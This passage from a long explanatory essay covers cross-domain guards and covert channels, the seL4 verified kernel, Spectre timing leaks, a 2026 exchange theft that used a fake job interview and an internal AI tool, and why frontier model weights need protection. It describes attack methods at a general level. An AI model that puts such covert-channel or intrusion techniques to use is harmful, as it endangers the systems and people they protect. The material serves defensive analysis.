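Other remedies slow the system less. Many operating systems number each new program in sequence, so one program can tell from the numbers whether another has just started something. Information can pass between them this way at 10 to 500 bits per second. Assigning the numbers at random nearly eliminates this channel and hardly affects performance. Making the computer's clocks slightly unreliable, which blurs signals based on timing, slowed one test system by 5 or 6%.

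Records of suspicious activity may show an investigator that someone used a channel but not what leaked, because the attacker can encrypt the data first. The Orange Book also required only that a system be able to record such use, not that anyone turn the recording on.

Modern guards still limit covert channels instead of eliminating them. Owl Cyber Defense (2025) advertises a guard for live video that reduces covert channels "to an acceptable risk", but doesn't give a rate.

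### Cost, delay and exceptions

Adam estimates that a new guard takes at least two to five years to develop and costs millions of dollars, so he advises agencies to buy or modify an existing one. Even then, an Army unit needs a request signed by a colonel or a civilian of equivalent rank, validation by an Army office, and approval from two Department of Defense committees. It may not buy the guard until the department approves. One official must then authorise the unit to operate the guard, and another must authorise the connection. After that, the guard needs regular patches and a new accreditation every year.

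Raise the Bar has probably added to these costs. Owl Cyber Defense's *A Brief Note on Raise the Bar and One-Way Transfer* predicted that it would affect price, performance and procedures, and that some vendors would leave the market. Owl sells guards and might benefit if its competitors left, but more filters require more processing and testing.

The filters may be built to withstand a determined attacker, but officials still decide case by case how much residual risk to take. Department of Defense policy requires them to balance the operational need for each flow of information against the risk to all the networks it affects. They may approve an urgent connection within 24 to 48 hours, and may grant exceptions for guards that are not on the baseline list. The 2022 memorandum also lets agency heads exempt military and intelligence systems when its requirements are impracticable or contrary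 to national security, but the agency heads must explain why they accept the extra risk.

### Ways around the guard

The best-known failures bypassed guards rather than defeating their filters. In 2008 someone plugged an infected flash drive into a US military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The malware spread through both unclassified and classified networks, partly because people carried drives between computers. William Lynn, the deputy defense secretary, disclosed the episode in 2010 and blamed a foreign intelligence agency. He wrote that the malware had put the attackers in a position to send data to servers under foreign control, but he did not say how much data, if any, they had taken. The Pentagon banned removable drives in November 2008 and partly lifted the ban in 2010.

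Hand-carried transfers between networks are still legitimate. *Birds of a Feather*, a set of slides from Sandia (Bachicha, 2022), lists "Sneakernet", which means carrying data by hand on portable media, alongside data diodes as a way to move data between networks. Under the Department of Defense's policy, a senior official may authorise designated people to do this with media that they mark and account for. Adam gives reducing leaks and infections from removable media as one reason to install guards. But a guard that is slow or rejects a format people need also gives them a reason to use removable media instead.

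Insiders can use the same route to take information out. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, used rewritable discs to copy hundreds of thousands of military reports and diplomatic cables from classified systems, and gave the files to WikiLeaks. A disc holds about 700 megabytes, which would take 177 years to leak through a covert channel at one bit per second.

Gligor's guide leaves out covert channels that only administrators can exploit, calling them an "irrelevant threat" because administrators have more effective ways to disclose secrets. Edward Snowden, who had worked as a systems administrator for NSA contractors, showed this in 2013 when he gave journalists a large collection of the agency's documents. Adam's briefing now includes malicious administrators and tampering by suppliers among the threats to guards.

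## The seL4 kernel: a mathematical proof in place of testing

An attacker who takes over the operating system beneath a cross-domain guard can bypass the guard's filters. In 2009, researchers in Sydney finished a machine-checked proof that the C code of a small operating-system kernel, seL4, behaves exactly as specified, whatever calls other programs make to it, provided the proof's assumptions hold.

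### What a kernel is

A processor runs software in at least two modes. In the ordinary mode, the hardware stops each program from touching memory that belongs to others. The kernel is the software that runs in the privileged mode, where nothing is off limits. It decides which program runs next and which memory each program may use. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) point out in *seL4*, the paper that announced the proof, that any fault in the kernel can therefore undermine the rest of the system. A kernel bug may expose every file and password on the machine, not just the photos that a bug in a photo viewer might expose.

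Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code. In the overview *seL4*, Heiser (2026), one of the kernel's creators, applies a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per 1,000 lines and concludes that these systems have thousands of faults. A microkernel like seL4 runs only the minimum code in privileged mode. Device drivers, file systems and networking run as ordinary programs, so a faulty driver can't overwrite the kernel. This makes the trusted computing base much smaller but not necessarily correct, and Heiser notes that several commercial microkernels have had critical vulnerabilities.

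### What testing misses

*seL4*, a shorter magazine version of the 2009 paper, illustrates the limits of testing with a tiny program in which x, y and z are whole numbers:

    if (x < y) z = x / y;
    else       z = y / x;

Suppose a tester tries x = 4 and y = 2, then x = 8 and y = 16. The two tests cover both lines and both branches, so a coverage report would show 100%. But the first line divides by zero if x is −1 and y is 0, and the second line does if x is 0 and y is −1.

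Besides these two remaining bugs, the code has two more that the article doesn't count. On most computers, C's standard whole numbers run from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. Dividing the lowest by −1 gives 2,147,483,648, which is one too large to store. This overflow can happen on either line. Random tests would need about four billion attempts on average to hit a division by zero, and about nine billion billion to hit one of the overflows.

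For each division, a verification tool requires a proof that the divisor is not zero and that the result will fit. On the first line, the only known fact is that x is less than y. That does not rule out y = 0, so the proof fails and the programmer has to add a check.

The seL4 team found 160 bugs in the kernel's C code. Testing and early use caught 16, and the proof work caught the other 144. Most were typos, misreadings of the specification or incomplete updates, but many could have crashed the kernel or created a security hole. The ratio probably overstates the advantage of proof, because the early use was mainly student projects and work on a version for another processor, not a commercial test programme.

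### From the specification to the machine code

The proof connects four descriptions of the kernel, each more detailed than the one before. They differ, for example, in how they describe the scheduler, which chooses the next program to run.

| Layer | What it describes | How it chooses the next program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abstract specification | what the kernel does, but not how | picks any program that is ready, or stays idle |
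| Executable model | the algorithms and data structures | picks the ready program with the highest priority, with equals taking turns |
| C code | the program as its authors wrote it | searches an array of queues |
| Binary | the instructions that the processor runs | carries out the same search |

The programmers first wrote a prototype in Haskell, a programming language close to mathematical notation. A tool translated the prototype into Isabelle/HOL, the software the team used to write its proofs, and this translation became the executable model. The programmers then rewrote the kernel by hand in C to make it fast.

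A lower layer "refines" an upper one if the upper layer permits everything the lower one can do. To prove this, the team defined a relation R that holds when a state s of the lower layer matches a state σ of the upper one. They then showed that for every step the kernel can take,

if R(σ, s) and s → s′, then there is a σ′ such that σ → σ′ and R(σ′, s′)

If the layers start in matching states, they still match after any number of steps. The security argument for Bell and LaPadula's rules has the same inductive form, but the seL4 proof covers the actual code. The team proved that the executable model refines the abstract specification and that the C code refines the executable model, so the C code also refines the specification.

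The proof has to hold whatever other programs do, so the team's model lets them make any change to the memory they can reach and send the kernel any request. The proof therefore covers malicious programs without anyone having to list their attacks.

The team proved more than 150 invariants, facts that must stay true whatever the kernel does, and this took about 80% of the effort on the first refinement. For example, the kernel keeps some lists in which each item points to the next item and back to the previous one, and these pointers must always agree. Code that doesn't edit the lists might still overwrite a pointer by accident, so the proof had to cover every kernel operation.

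The 2009 proof stopped at the C code and assumed that the compiler, which turns C into machine instructions, worked correctly. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes how a later project removed this assumption by using automated tools to prove that the binary behaves as specified in the C proof. The tools combine several provers, so Isabelle hasn't checked the whole result as a single theorem, but the logical steps do fit together.

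A mistake in the proof itself is unlikely, because a small core within Isabelle checks every step. Isabelle's users write "sorry" where a proof is missing, and the team removed the last one on July 29, 2009.

If the assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes, gets stuck in an endless loop, or writes past the end of an array. A critic could object that the proof shows only that the code has no more bugs than the specification. McLean's System Z had already shown that a system can obey its formal rules and still protect nothing. The team responded by proving security theorems about the specification. These theorems also apply to the code because the code is proven to refine the specification.

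### Integrity and confidentiality

seL4 controls access through capabilities, tokens that identify an object, such as a page of memory or a message channel, and say what the holder may do with it. A system's designer decides which capabilities each component starts with. A policy summarizes the result as a map of which components may read, write or send messages to which others.

The integrity theorem shows that when a component calls the kernel, the call changes only what the policy allows that component to change. A companion theorem shows that no component can gain more authority than the policy gives it, so the protection continues from one step to the next. Both theorems require a sensible policy, which must not, for example, let an untrusted component pass capabilities to components outside its own group.

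Confidentiality is harder to state, because reading a secret doesn't alter it. The theorem compares two hypothetical runs of the same system. Everything that may influence component P is identical in both, but everything else, including the other components' secrets, can differ. If what P can observe never differs between the runs, the secrets have not reached it.

The team had to change the kernel to prove this. The original scheduler's choices could depend on what components were doing, which would have let one component signal to another. The team replaced that scheduler with one that gives groups of components turns in a fixed order.

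The specification also had to change, because one that leaves choices open to the program can permit leaks. Suppose a specification allows a public variable to be either 0 or 1. A program that sets the variable to match a secret bit satisfies the specification but reveals the secret. Removing such choices and repairing the earlier proofs took 18.5 person-months, almost as much effort as the confidentiality proof itself, which took 20.4.

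The confidentiality theorem also covers policies that let a secret component send messages to a public one only through a "downgrader". Cross-domain guards are laid out this way. The kernel can ensure that messages don't bypass the downgrader but, as with Bell and LaPadula's proof, it can't ensure that the downgrader releases the right ones.

In *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*, Klein describes a device that connects one terminal to either of two networks with different classifications and must never let information pass between them. Copies of the Linux operating system, each with around a million lines of code, do much of the work, and the designers assume these copies are hostile. When the user switches networks, a manager program of about 2,000 lines destroys the Linux copy that was handling the traffic, clears the network cards and starts a new copy. The manager is the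 only component above the kernel that must be trusted while the device is running. When Klein wrote, the team had not yet proved every link between this design and the code.

### Which processors have which proofs

The kernel runs on several types of processor, and each version needs its own proofs. The table combines *Verified Configurations*, from the seL4 Foundation, which looks after the kernel, with more recent announcements in the Foundation's *seL4 News*. A dash means that neither source lists a completed proof.

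| Version | C code matches specification | Integrity | Confidentiality | Binary matches C code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32-bit Arm | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 32-bit Arm, with support for virtual machines | yes | – | – | – |
| 64-bit Arm | yes | yes | yes, since 2026 | – |
| 64-bit RISC-V | yes | yes | yes | – |
| 64-bit RISC-V, with new real-time features | yes, since 2026 | – | – | – |
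| 64-bit Intel and AMD | yes, except an optimized route for messages | – | – | – |

Even these entries apply only to particular settings and circuit boards. The full set of proofs for 32-bit Arm, for example, covers a board called the Sabre Lite. The proofs also assume that the kernel runs on a single processor core, whereas most modern computers have several. Andronick, one of the proof's leaders, warns in the slides *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that someone who has downloaded seL4 does not necessarily have a verified kernel.

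### Size and cost

*Proof Statistics*, by Trustworthy Systems, the research group that created seL4, gives the size of the project in 2009. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, a readable form of machine instructions. The proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C and was about 200,000 lines long. Heiser says the proofs now total well over a million lines.

The project took about 25 person-years, including exploratory work that the team did not use. Klein and colleagues (2014) counted 22.7 person-years: 2.2 to design and write the kernel, nine to build reusable tools, and about 11.5 for this kernel's specifications and proofs. They estimated that the same methods could produce another verified kernel in eight person-years.

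| What the figure includes | Person-years | Cost per line of C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole project (Klein) | 25 | about $700 |
| Verification of the kernel alone (Klein) | about 12 | less than $350 |
| Kernel, tools and proofs (Klein and colleagues) | 22.7 | $362 |
| A similar kernel, done again (Klein and colleagues) | 8 | $127 |
| Conventional high-level certification (rule of thumb) | – | about $1,000 |

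Klein's figures look higher partly because they imply about $250,000 per person-year, compared with about $140,000 in the 2014 paper. The security proofs added $78 per line.

The last row refers to EAL6, the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating secure products. Even the highest level doesn't require a formal proof that the code matches the design. The seL4 proof therefore seems to give more assurance for less money, but Klein concedes that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because certification involves work besides verification. All the seL4 figures also come from people who worked on seL4.

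Verifying a large program would take much more effort per line, because the total effort grows with roughly the square of the specification's size. If a kernel 1,000 times as large had a specification 1,000 times as long, verifying it in one piece would take a million times the effort, or about 11 million person-years. Splitting it into 1,000 modules could in theory reduce this to 11,000 person-years, but the modules would have to interact very little, and the parts of a kernel usually depend heavily on one another.

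Changing the code can also require a lot of proof work. When the team added a faster way to reply to messages, it altered less than 5% of the code but broke assumptions throughout the proof. Repairing the proof took about a year of one person's work, or 17% of the original proof effort.

Verification no longer slows a kernel much. In the late 1970s, researchers on the UCLA Secure Unix project tried to verify a kernel. They completed only about 20% of the proofs of its code, and the simplifications they made for verification left the kernel about ten times slower. In 2014 the verified seL4 took 227 processor cycles to send a message between programs, compared with 188 for the team's fastest unverified version.

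### What the proofs assume

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions on which the guarantee depends:

- The processor and memory work as the manufacturer describes, and nobody has tampered with them.
- The assembly code, about 340 lines on Arm, is correct. It handles entry to and exit from the kernel and some direct control of the hardware.
- The boot code, about 1,200 lines, leaves the kernel in a correct starting state.
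- The kernel correctly manages the processor's caches, small fast memories that hold copies of recently used data.
- Devices that can write directly to memory, such as some network cards, do not overwrite the kernel.

The security theorems also require the designer to configure the system to match the policy. For some versions, a verified program can set up this configuration from a written description. Confidentiality has stricter conditions. For example, components can't receive ordinary interrupts from devices, so drivers must keep checking for new data.

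The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009, despite continuous testing and more than a decade of use. But people have found small defects in every kind of code that the proofs leave out, including the unproved parts of verified versions.

In July 2026 the Foundation fixed a more serious bug, which it rated critical. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026), a program with enough authority over memory could crash the whole system by requesting a cache operation on a page that was no longer in use. The bug was in every earlier version for 32-bit Arm without virtual-machine support, including the verified ones. The theorem that the kernel never crashes was still valid, but it assumed correct cache management and so did not rule out this crash. The same release fixed an error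 in the unverified code that switches between programs. That error could let one program overwrite a value belonging to another.

### Timing channels

Klein and colleagues wrote in 2014 that none of their models represented time, so the confidentiality theorem could establish very little about timing channels, in which one program gets information from how long an operation takes. Timing channels are among the covert channels that worried the designers of guards.

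Spectre, a family of attacks disclosed in January 2018, shows how serious this gap can be. Modern processors predict which instructions will come next and start executing them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but data it fetched along the way may stay in the cache. An attacker can make the processor read a secret after a wrong prediction and use that secret to choose which memory location to fetch. The attacker then times reads from several locations. An unusually fast read shows that its location is in the cache, which reveals part of the secret.

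A program can leak data this way even if every instruction produces the correct result. seL4's confidentiality theorem, which the team finished proving in 2012, never covered such leaks, so Spectre did not refute it. But anyone who took the theorem to mean that secrets could not leak would have been mistaken.

The seL4 researchers' answer is "time protection", which aims to stop one component's activity from affecting the timing that another component sees. One method is to clear caches when the processor switches between components. The proof that time protection works is unfinished. *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026), a talk from June, dealt with obstacles to the proof. *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, 2026) was still setting out the next steps in September.

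### Attacks on a helicopter and a drone

In the 2010s, DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested the approach on real aircraft in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. One aircraft was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Engineers rebuilt its mission computer's software on top of seL4 and confined the less trustworthy parts, including a copy of Linux that handled the camera, to their own compartments.

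DARPA gave a team of professional attackers full control of the Linux compartment, which a real attacker would have had to break into first. The team could disrupt that compartment but could not escape it to interfere with the rest of the helicopter. DARPA later invited hackers at the 2021 DEF CON security conference to try to take over a drone protected by seL4, and Heiser reports that nobody succeeded.

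These results are weak evidence that no attack exists, since a more skilled or patient team might have found one. They are mainly useful for checking the proof's assumptions, such as whether the engineers had configured the compartments correctly. The attackers were also trying to seize control, so we can infer little from their failure about whether secrets could leak through timing.

### AI-written proofs

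People wrote most of the seL4 proofs by hand, and the original proof took a team about four years. AI can now write machine-checked proofs of comparable difficulty in mathematics. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) describes the first complete machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote in 11 days. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, October 2026) announces a machine-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof of about 15,000 pages. Dozens of agents directed by the company's staff finished it in 24 days and found errors, most of them minor, in the published arguments.

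Nobody has to trust the AI in these projects, because a small program checks every step. The same would be true of an AI-written proof about a kernel. Much of the labour on seL4, such as proving invariants and repairing proofs after a change, seems well suited to agents that can try many approaches and immediately check whether each one works. David Hardin of Collins Aerospace writes in the programme of the seL4 Summit (2026) that AI agents are quickly lowering the barriers to using formal methods.

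However, neither mathematical project dealt with system software, so their speed does not show what verifying a kernel would now cost per line. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, and mathematicians agree on what it means. seL4's abstract specification was about 4,900 lines long in 2009, and people still have to judge whether it describes the kernel they want. If an AI writes both the specification and the proof, the checker will accept a valid proof even if the specification describes the wrong property.

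If proofs took less effort, the list of assumptions could be shorter. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues explained in 2009 that their method could handle the assembly and boot code, but they left it out to make the best use of limited resources. Other researchers had already verified similar code. Extending the proof to cache management might have exposed the crashing bug years before 2026.

For now, the Foundation is auditing these areas by other means. Its next release, 17.0.0, fixed further problems in unverified versions and in code the proofs don't cover. Anthropic had reported several of them.

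Timing channels are harder to remove because a proof about them needs an accurate description of how long hardware operations take. The official descriptions of processor instructions deliberately omit timing, and Heiser notes that Arm no longer publishes instruction timings. The seL4 team has recently redone its analysis of the kernel's longest possible running times on RISC-V processors whose designs are open to inspection.

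## What the five cases share, and why they adopt the stricter standard

The seL4 team proved its kernel correct without knowing who would use it or what harm a failure would cause them. The other four guarantees each began as an attempt to prevent a particular disaster, such as a hydrogen bomb exploding in a plane crash. So it helps to separate the reasons for wanting such a guarantee from the conditions that make it possible.

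People want a guarantee when a loss would be very large, would be irreversible, might come from a capable and patient opponent or an unforeseen accident, and might go unnoticed (the first four rows of the table). A guarantee is easier to get when the forbidden event can be stated briefly, only a small core needs protection, few copies of the system exist, users can tolerate some lost function, and the owner can pay for the work and refuse to deploy anything that falls short (the other five rows).

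| Feature | Warheads | Launch | Keys | Guards | seL4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very large loss | yes | yes | in wartime | on some links | for some users |
| No recovery | yes | yes | for messages already recorded | for secrets already out | for some users |
| Capable opponent or unforeseeable accident | accident | insider | spy or bribed insider | foreign intelligence service | hostile program |
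| Failure may go unseen | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Short statement of the forbidden event | yes | yes | yes | only for rigid formats | no, but exact |
| Small protected core | yes | locks yes, crews no | no | one-way links yes, filters no | yes |
| Few instances | thousands | thousands | thousands of accounts | one or more per link | unlimited copies |
| Tolerance for lost function | after an accident | very little | some | some | varies by user |
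| Owner can pay and refuse to deploy | yes | yes | yes | yes, with exceptions | nobody can refuse a user |

### When people want a guarantee

Only one of the nine features, a capable opponent or an unforeseeable accident, is present in every case. Carl Walske's limit for warhead accidents, for example, doesn't involve an opponent. Either one makes experience a poor guide. A shop can use last year's thefts to budget for next year's, but 32 nuclear weapon accidents without a nuclear explosion gave little evidence about how the 33rd would end, and a clean inventory of the Navy's keys couldn't show whether John Walker had copied them.

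Not every failure in these cases would cause a very large loss. Most keys protected routine messages, and a guard that only brings weather forecasts into a headquarters may never face a serious attack. But the Navy could not tell in advance which messages would matter, and much of Walker's damage came from how many he exposed. The rules therefore applied to whole classes of keys, such as all those for Top Secret traffic, and custodians didn't have to estimate each key's importance.

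In the four military cases, at least part of the loss is permanent. A new key protects only future messages, and nobody can recall a document that a foreign government has read. The need for strict protection falls when the harm expires. An expired key for identifying friendly aircraft, for example, soon needed no protection.

Ordinary security needs time to respond. A company that notices an intruder can disconnect machines and limit the damage. That is impossible when a failure is hidden, because nobody knows to respond, or when it is over at once, as a nuclear explosion is. Failures therefore don't have to be hidden to call for the stricter standard. Nobody would overlook a nuclear explosion or a missile launch, although the weaknesses that might lead to one, such as circuit boards that conduct electricity when they char, can stay hidden for years.

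So a near-worst-case guarantee seems most justified when an owner can neither learn the risk from small failures nor repair a large one. The size of the loss then determines how much the guarantee is worth.

### When someone can give one

An exact statement of the forbidden event matters more than a short one. No filter can reliably apply the three-word rule "release nothing secret" to free text. The seL4 specification runs to thousands of lines, but a computer can check the kernel against all of it. Guard makers do best where they can replace the broad rule with a narrow, exact one, such as a permitted range for a latitude.

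The size of the protected core seems to matter more. The most convincing evidence in the five cases concerns small things that engineers can examine completely: a strong link in a warhead, an optical fibre with no light source at the receiving end, a kernel of 8,700 lines. Key custody is the clearest counterexample. A key is tiny, but everyone who could copy it was effectively part of the trusted computing base, and the Navy had thousands of such people. Remote keying was an attempt to remove them from it.

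A strict standard is easier to meet when there are few instances, if each one needs its own protection. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Summary Report* (2015), an account of a workshop with weapons scientists and government officials, cites public estimates of about 2,300 deployed American warheads and 2,400 in reserve. Refurbishing 400 B61 bombs was then estimated to cost $8 billion to $10 billion, or $20 million to $25 million each. That money covered much more than safety, but it shows how much a government will spend on a single weapon.

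Software is different because one proof covers every copy that runs in the verified configuration. At $362 for each of 8,700 lines, seL4 and its original proofs cost about $3 million, less than a sixth of the price of one refurbished bomb. If 1,000 products shared that cost, each would pay about $3,000. At that price, the usual cost-benefit rule could justify a kernel with a near-worst-case guarantee even for a company that risks only ordinary losses, although the company would still have to configure the kernel correctly and secure everything built on top of it.

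seL4 therefore shows that a guarantee can exist without an urgent need for it. The reverse is also true. A president's decision to launch could cause a larger loss than anything else in the five cases, and nobody could undo it, but there is no guarantee that the decision will be sound.

The reason is that the military won't accept the loss of function that such a guarantee would require, since a second official with a veto might not be reachable in time. Many of the other gaps in the five cases exist for the same reason. The Navy kept a more sensitive explosive in its W88 warhead because the safer one would have reduced range or payload. Officials can approve an urgent connection between networks within a day or two. Warheads are easier to protect against accidents because they don't need to work after being in a fire.

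An owner who can pay for the stricter standard must also be willing to refuse systems that don't meet it. The Air Force had the money and authority to take the SRAM-A missile off its alert bombers, but did so only 16 years after engineers first raised concerns. The seL4 Foundation can describe which configurations have proofs, but it has no authority to stop anyone from running others.

### A $6.3 billion theft under commercial protection

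On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. American investigators blamed a North Korean hacking group (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). In a statement, the FBI held North Korea itself responsible (quoted in Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). North Korea rejects the accusation.

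According to Binance's own investigation, summarized in The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026), the attackers were patient. In June a developer who worked on the exchange's wallets, the accounts that hold its coins, downloaded a tool that the attackers had altered. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the passwords, but the attackers had learned who worked on the wallets. In September another engineer, who was looking for a new job, went through a fake interview process, including a video call with the head of a fictitious company, and then downloaded malicious code. On October 20 the attackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the systems of two wallet developers.

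Nine days later, the attackers launched the theft from one developer's computer, using credentials stolen from the other. They had reached both developers by the same route, so the two were not independent, whether or not Binance intended them to check each other.

Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published within hours of the theft, reported no evidence that the attackers had obtained the wallets' private keys. The attackers had found a way to submit withdrawals through Binance's own systems, so they may not have needed the keys. The first transfers emptied five wallets of 233 million units of one currency in four minutes. Binance received an alert and began to investigate, but had to devise new procedures to revoke the attackers' permissions. The last unauthorized transfer came nearly four hours after the first.

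The large loss, the capable opponent, and transfers that nobody could simply reverse were therefore all reasons to want a near-worst-case guarantee. Binance had also had plenty of warning. It reported stopping 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026. Even if all of them came before the theft and were independent attempts of the same kind, the 3/n rule would only have shown that the next attempt had less than about a 5% chance of success. The record was even weaker evidence than that because the attackers could learn from their failures.

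Binance could repair its loss with money, but no fund could replace a city or restore the secrecy of a million decrypted naval messages. A stolen coin may never be recovered, but another coin of the same currency is just as valuable to the customer. Two days after the theft, Binance (2026) reported that it had set aside $6.34 billion of company funds and had already replaced 90% of the stolen assets. It used its corporate treasury and two reserve funds, and bought coins on the market. The exchange reopened for withdrawals within days.

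Replacing the coins did not repair all the harm. Binance and its partners froze about $2.85 billion, which left roughly $3.4 billion outside their control. Greig quotes a public post by Cynthia Kaiser, a former deputy director at the FBI, who wrote that North Korea uses stolen money to fund its weapons of mass destruction. If some of the money pays for a nuclear weapon, the theft still harms North Korea's neighbours, even though Binance's customers have been repaid. A government that counted this harm might demand stricter protection than an exchange would choose for itself.

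Some of the conditions for a guarantee were present. The forbidden event is easy to define, since coins should never leave a wallet unless their owner has asked for the transfer. There were few wallets to protect, and Binance could evidently afford a great deal of security. But the stolen coins were in "hot" wallets, which stay connected to the internet so that customers can withdraw money quickly. Keeping more coins offline, or having several people approve every large withdrawal by hand, would have made the theft harder but the exchange slower, and low tolerance for this loss of function was probably the main obstacle to a guarantee.

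The theft doesn't prove that commercial protection was the wrong choice. If the chance of such a loss had been 1% a year, the expected loss would have been $63 million a year, and the Gordon–Loeb benchmark would have capped security spending against it at about $23 million. A far stricter system might have cost more than that in lost business alone. But nobody knows whether 1% is right, and a company under competitive pressure has a reason to hope the true figure is lower.

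### Whether the strict settings have given up on cost-benefit reasoning

In the military cases, the systems' owners may have abandoned cost-benefit reasoning altogether, or they may be applying it as usual to an enormous loss. If they had abandoned it, they would refuse any avoidable increase in risk, however much money or performance it saved, whereas if they still followed it, they would accept some increase for a large enough saving.

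The one-in-a-million limit for accidents is at least consistent with an ordinary calculation. Suppose that an accidental hydrogen bomb explosion would cost $1 trillion and that one weapon a year is in a serious accident. Cutting the chance of an explosion from one in 1,000 to one in a million is then worth

(10⁻³ − 10⁻⁶) × $10¹² ≈ $1 billion a year.

Cutting it again, to one in a billion, is worth only about another $1 million a year. A planner with these numbers would spend heavily to reach one in a million and very little to go further. I invented the numbers, and Walske did not derive his limit this way, but the example shows that a very strict limit can be rational without being absolute.

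The way officials applied the limit also suggests that they weighed costs against benefits, even if nobody put a dollar figure on the tradeoff. Twenty-two years after Walske's letter, almost half of the stockpile still lacked the modern safety design. The Union of Concerned Scientists found that the safer explosive was also adopted slowly. In 2014 three types of missile warhead still lacked it, and the plan for replacing them would have taken at least 40 years. Participants at the workshop agreed that the explosive would help but not on how much. On a submarine at sea it would make almost no difference, because the missile's propellant can detonate and would set off even the safer explosive. It would help more while crews were handling or transporting the warheads.

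A presidential directive from June 2003 set a long-term goal of technology that would make unauthorized use of American nuclear weapons "impossible without their remanufacture". That goal sounds absolute, but the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains the warheads, took the directive to require such technology, once someone had identified it, subject to cost and practicality.

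The rules that people must follow day to day support the other reading. A maintenance crew can't send one of its members home because the task looks harmless. A designer can't excuse a weak safety switch by saying that crashes are rare, because the limit applies to a weapon that has already crashed. A custodian of Top Secret keys needs a second person even for a routine message. These rules have exceptions, but the people following them generally can't create new ones by weighing the burden against the risk.

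Both readings are largely right, but they apply to different people. Senior officials weigh costs and benefits when they choose a rule, decide how quickly to apply it, or grant an exception. They then forbid most of the people who work under the rule to repeat the calculation.

Civil nuclear power has a similar division of labour. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, compares how several countries regulate it. American regulators require operators to show that the chance of damage to a reactor's core is below one in 10,000 per year. The French threshold is ten times stricter. In a country with 100 reactors, the American limit would permit an average of one damaged core per century and the French limit one per millennium. The gap supports their view that acceptable risk is largely a judgment call. But regulators make that judgment, so an American operator facing an expensive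 repair can't decide that one in 5,000 is good enough.

Britain gives operators more room to argue about cost. The test is whether a further reduction in risk is reasonably practicable, as in NIST's guidance, and fixed numbers matter less. But the regulator judges each operator's case and can withhold or revoke its licence, so the company that would pay for a safety measure doesn't make the final decision about whether it is worth the money.

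### What a fixed rule protects against

The main danger in letting a local manager do the calculation is that small probabilities are easy to get wrong and hard for anyone else to check. Suppose that a failure would cost $1 trillion and that a safeguard costing $10 million a year would prevent it entirely. The safeguard is worth buying if the yearly chance of failure is more than

$10⁷ ÷ $10¹² = 1 in 100,000.

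A manager who puts the chance at one in 50,000 should buy the safeguard, while one who puts it at one in 200,000 should not. Experience can't show which of them is right, because by the 3/n rule it would take about 300,000 years without a failure to show that the chance was below one in 100,000. The decision therefore rests on the manager's opinion. Because the manager knows that a low enough estimate would save $10 million, the estimate can drift downward even if no one lies.

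This bias doesn't last as long when failures are common. If a company estimates its yearly chance of a data breach at 2% when the true figure is 20%, it will probably find out within a few years, and insurers with many similar customers can find out sooner.

Some of the reassuring estimates about nuclear weapons made it easier for the people who made or accepted them to avoid an expensive change. Examples include the assurance President Eisenhower received before Goldsboro and the defense contractors' figures of one in ten billion. These estimates don't prove that anyone acted in bad faith.

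Fixed rules also stop small exceptions from adding up. If 1,000 units each allow themselves an independent risk of one in 10,000 per year, the chance that at least one of them has a disaster is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10% a year.

Every commander could truthfully say that their own unit's risk was tiny. Walske had seen the same problem in a limit that could apply to either one weapon or the whole stockpile. Local managers also tend to count only the losses that they or their organisation would bear. A company can't lose more than it owns, however much damage it does to others, so it can end up with too little protection even if it calculates its own interests honestly.

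A fixed rule sometimes wastes effort, as when two people must be present for a task that one could safely do alone. It may also encourage people to satisfy only the letter of the rule, as Strategic Air Command did if Bruce Blair was right about the code of eight zeros. A rule with no exceptions might be unworkable in an emergency, so most of these institutions allow some.

It matters who grants exemptions. Under the 2022 memorandum that covers cross-domain guards, agency heads grant them and must give their reasons. This takes the decision away from the person facing the deadline and creates a record that others can examine.

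Senior officials have budgets and deadlines too, so moving the decision up to them doesn't remove the bias. The officials who put off refitting the nuclear stockpile in the 1970s were at the top of the system, and no fixed rule forced them to act. The Drell panel's remedy was to place the burden of proof on whoever claimed that a weapon was safe. When nobody can estimate the probability of a disaster, this makes uncertainty a reason to keep the weapon out of service.

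## Protecting the weights of frontier models to the same standard

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learned in training, and whoever copies them has the model. They look like a promising candidate for a near-worst-case guarantee, because the event to prevent is easy to state as a copy leaving the company's control. Also, only a few organisations hold frontier weights, and they can afford to spend heavily on security.

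The main reason to want a guarantee is that nobody can undo a theft. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) reports at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two. A thief avoids the cost of training, reportedly $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, and needs only enough computers to run the copy. The thief can also use it without the company's restrictions or monitoring.

### How weights differ from a key

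A classified key poses a similar problem, since a spy can copy it and leave the original in the safe. But weights differ from keys in several ways.

| | Classified key | Frontier weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size | often 128 bits | a terabyte or more |
| Use | at set times, on a few machines per site | constant, on many machines |
| Scheduled replacement | daily or monthly | none |
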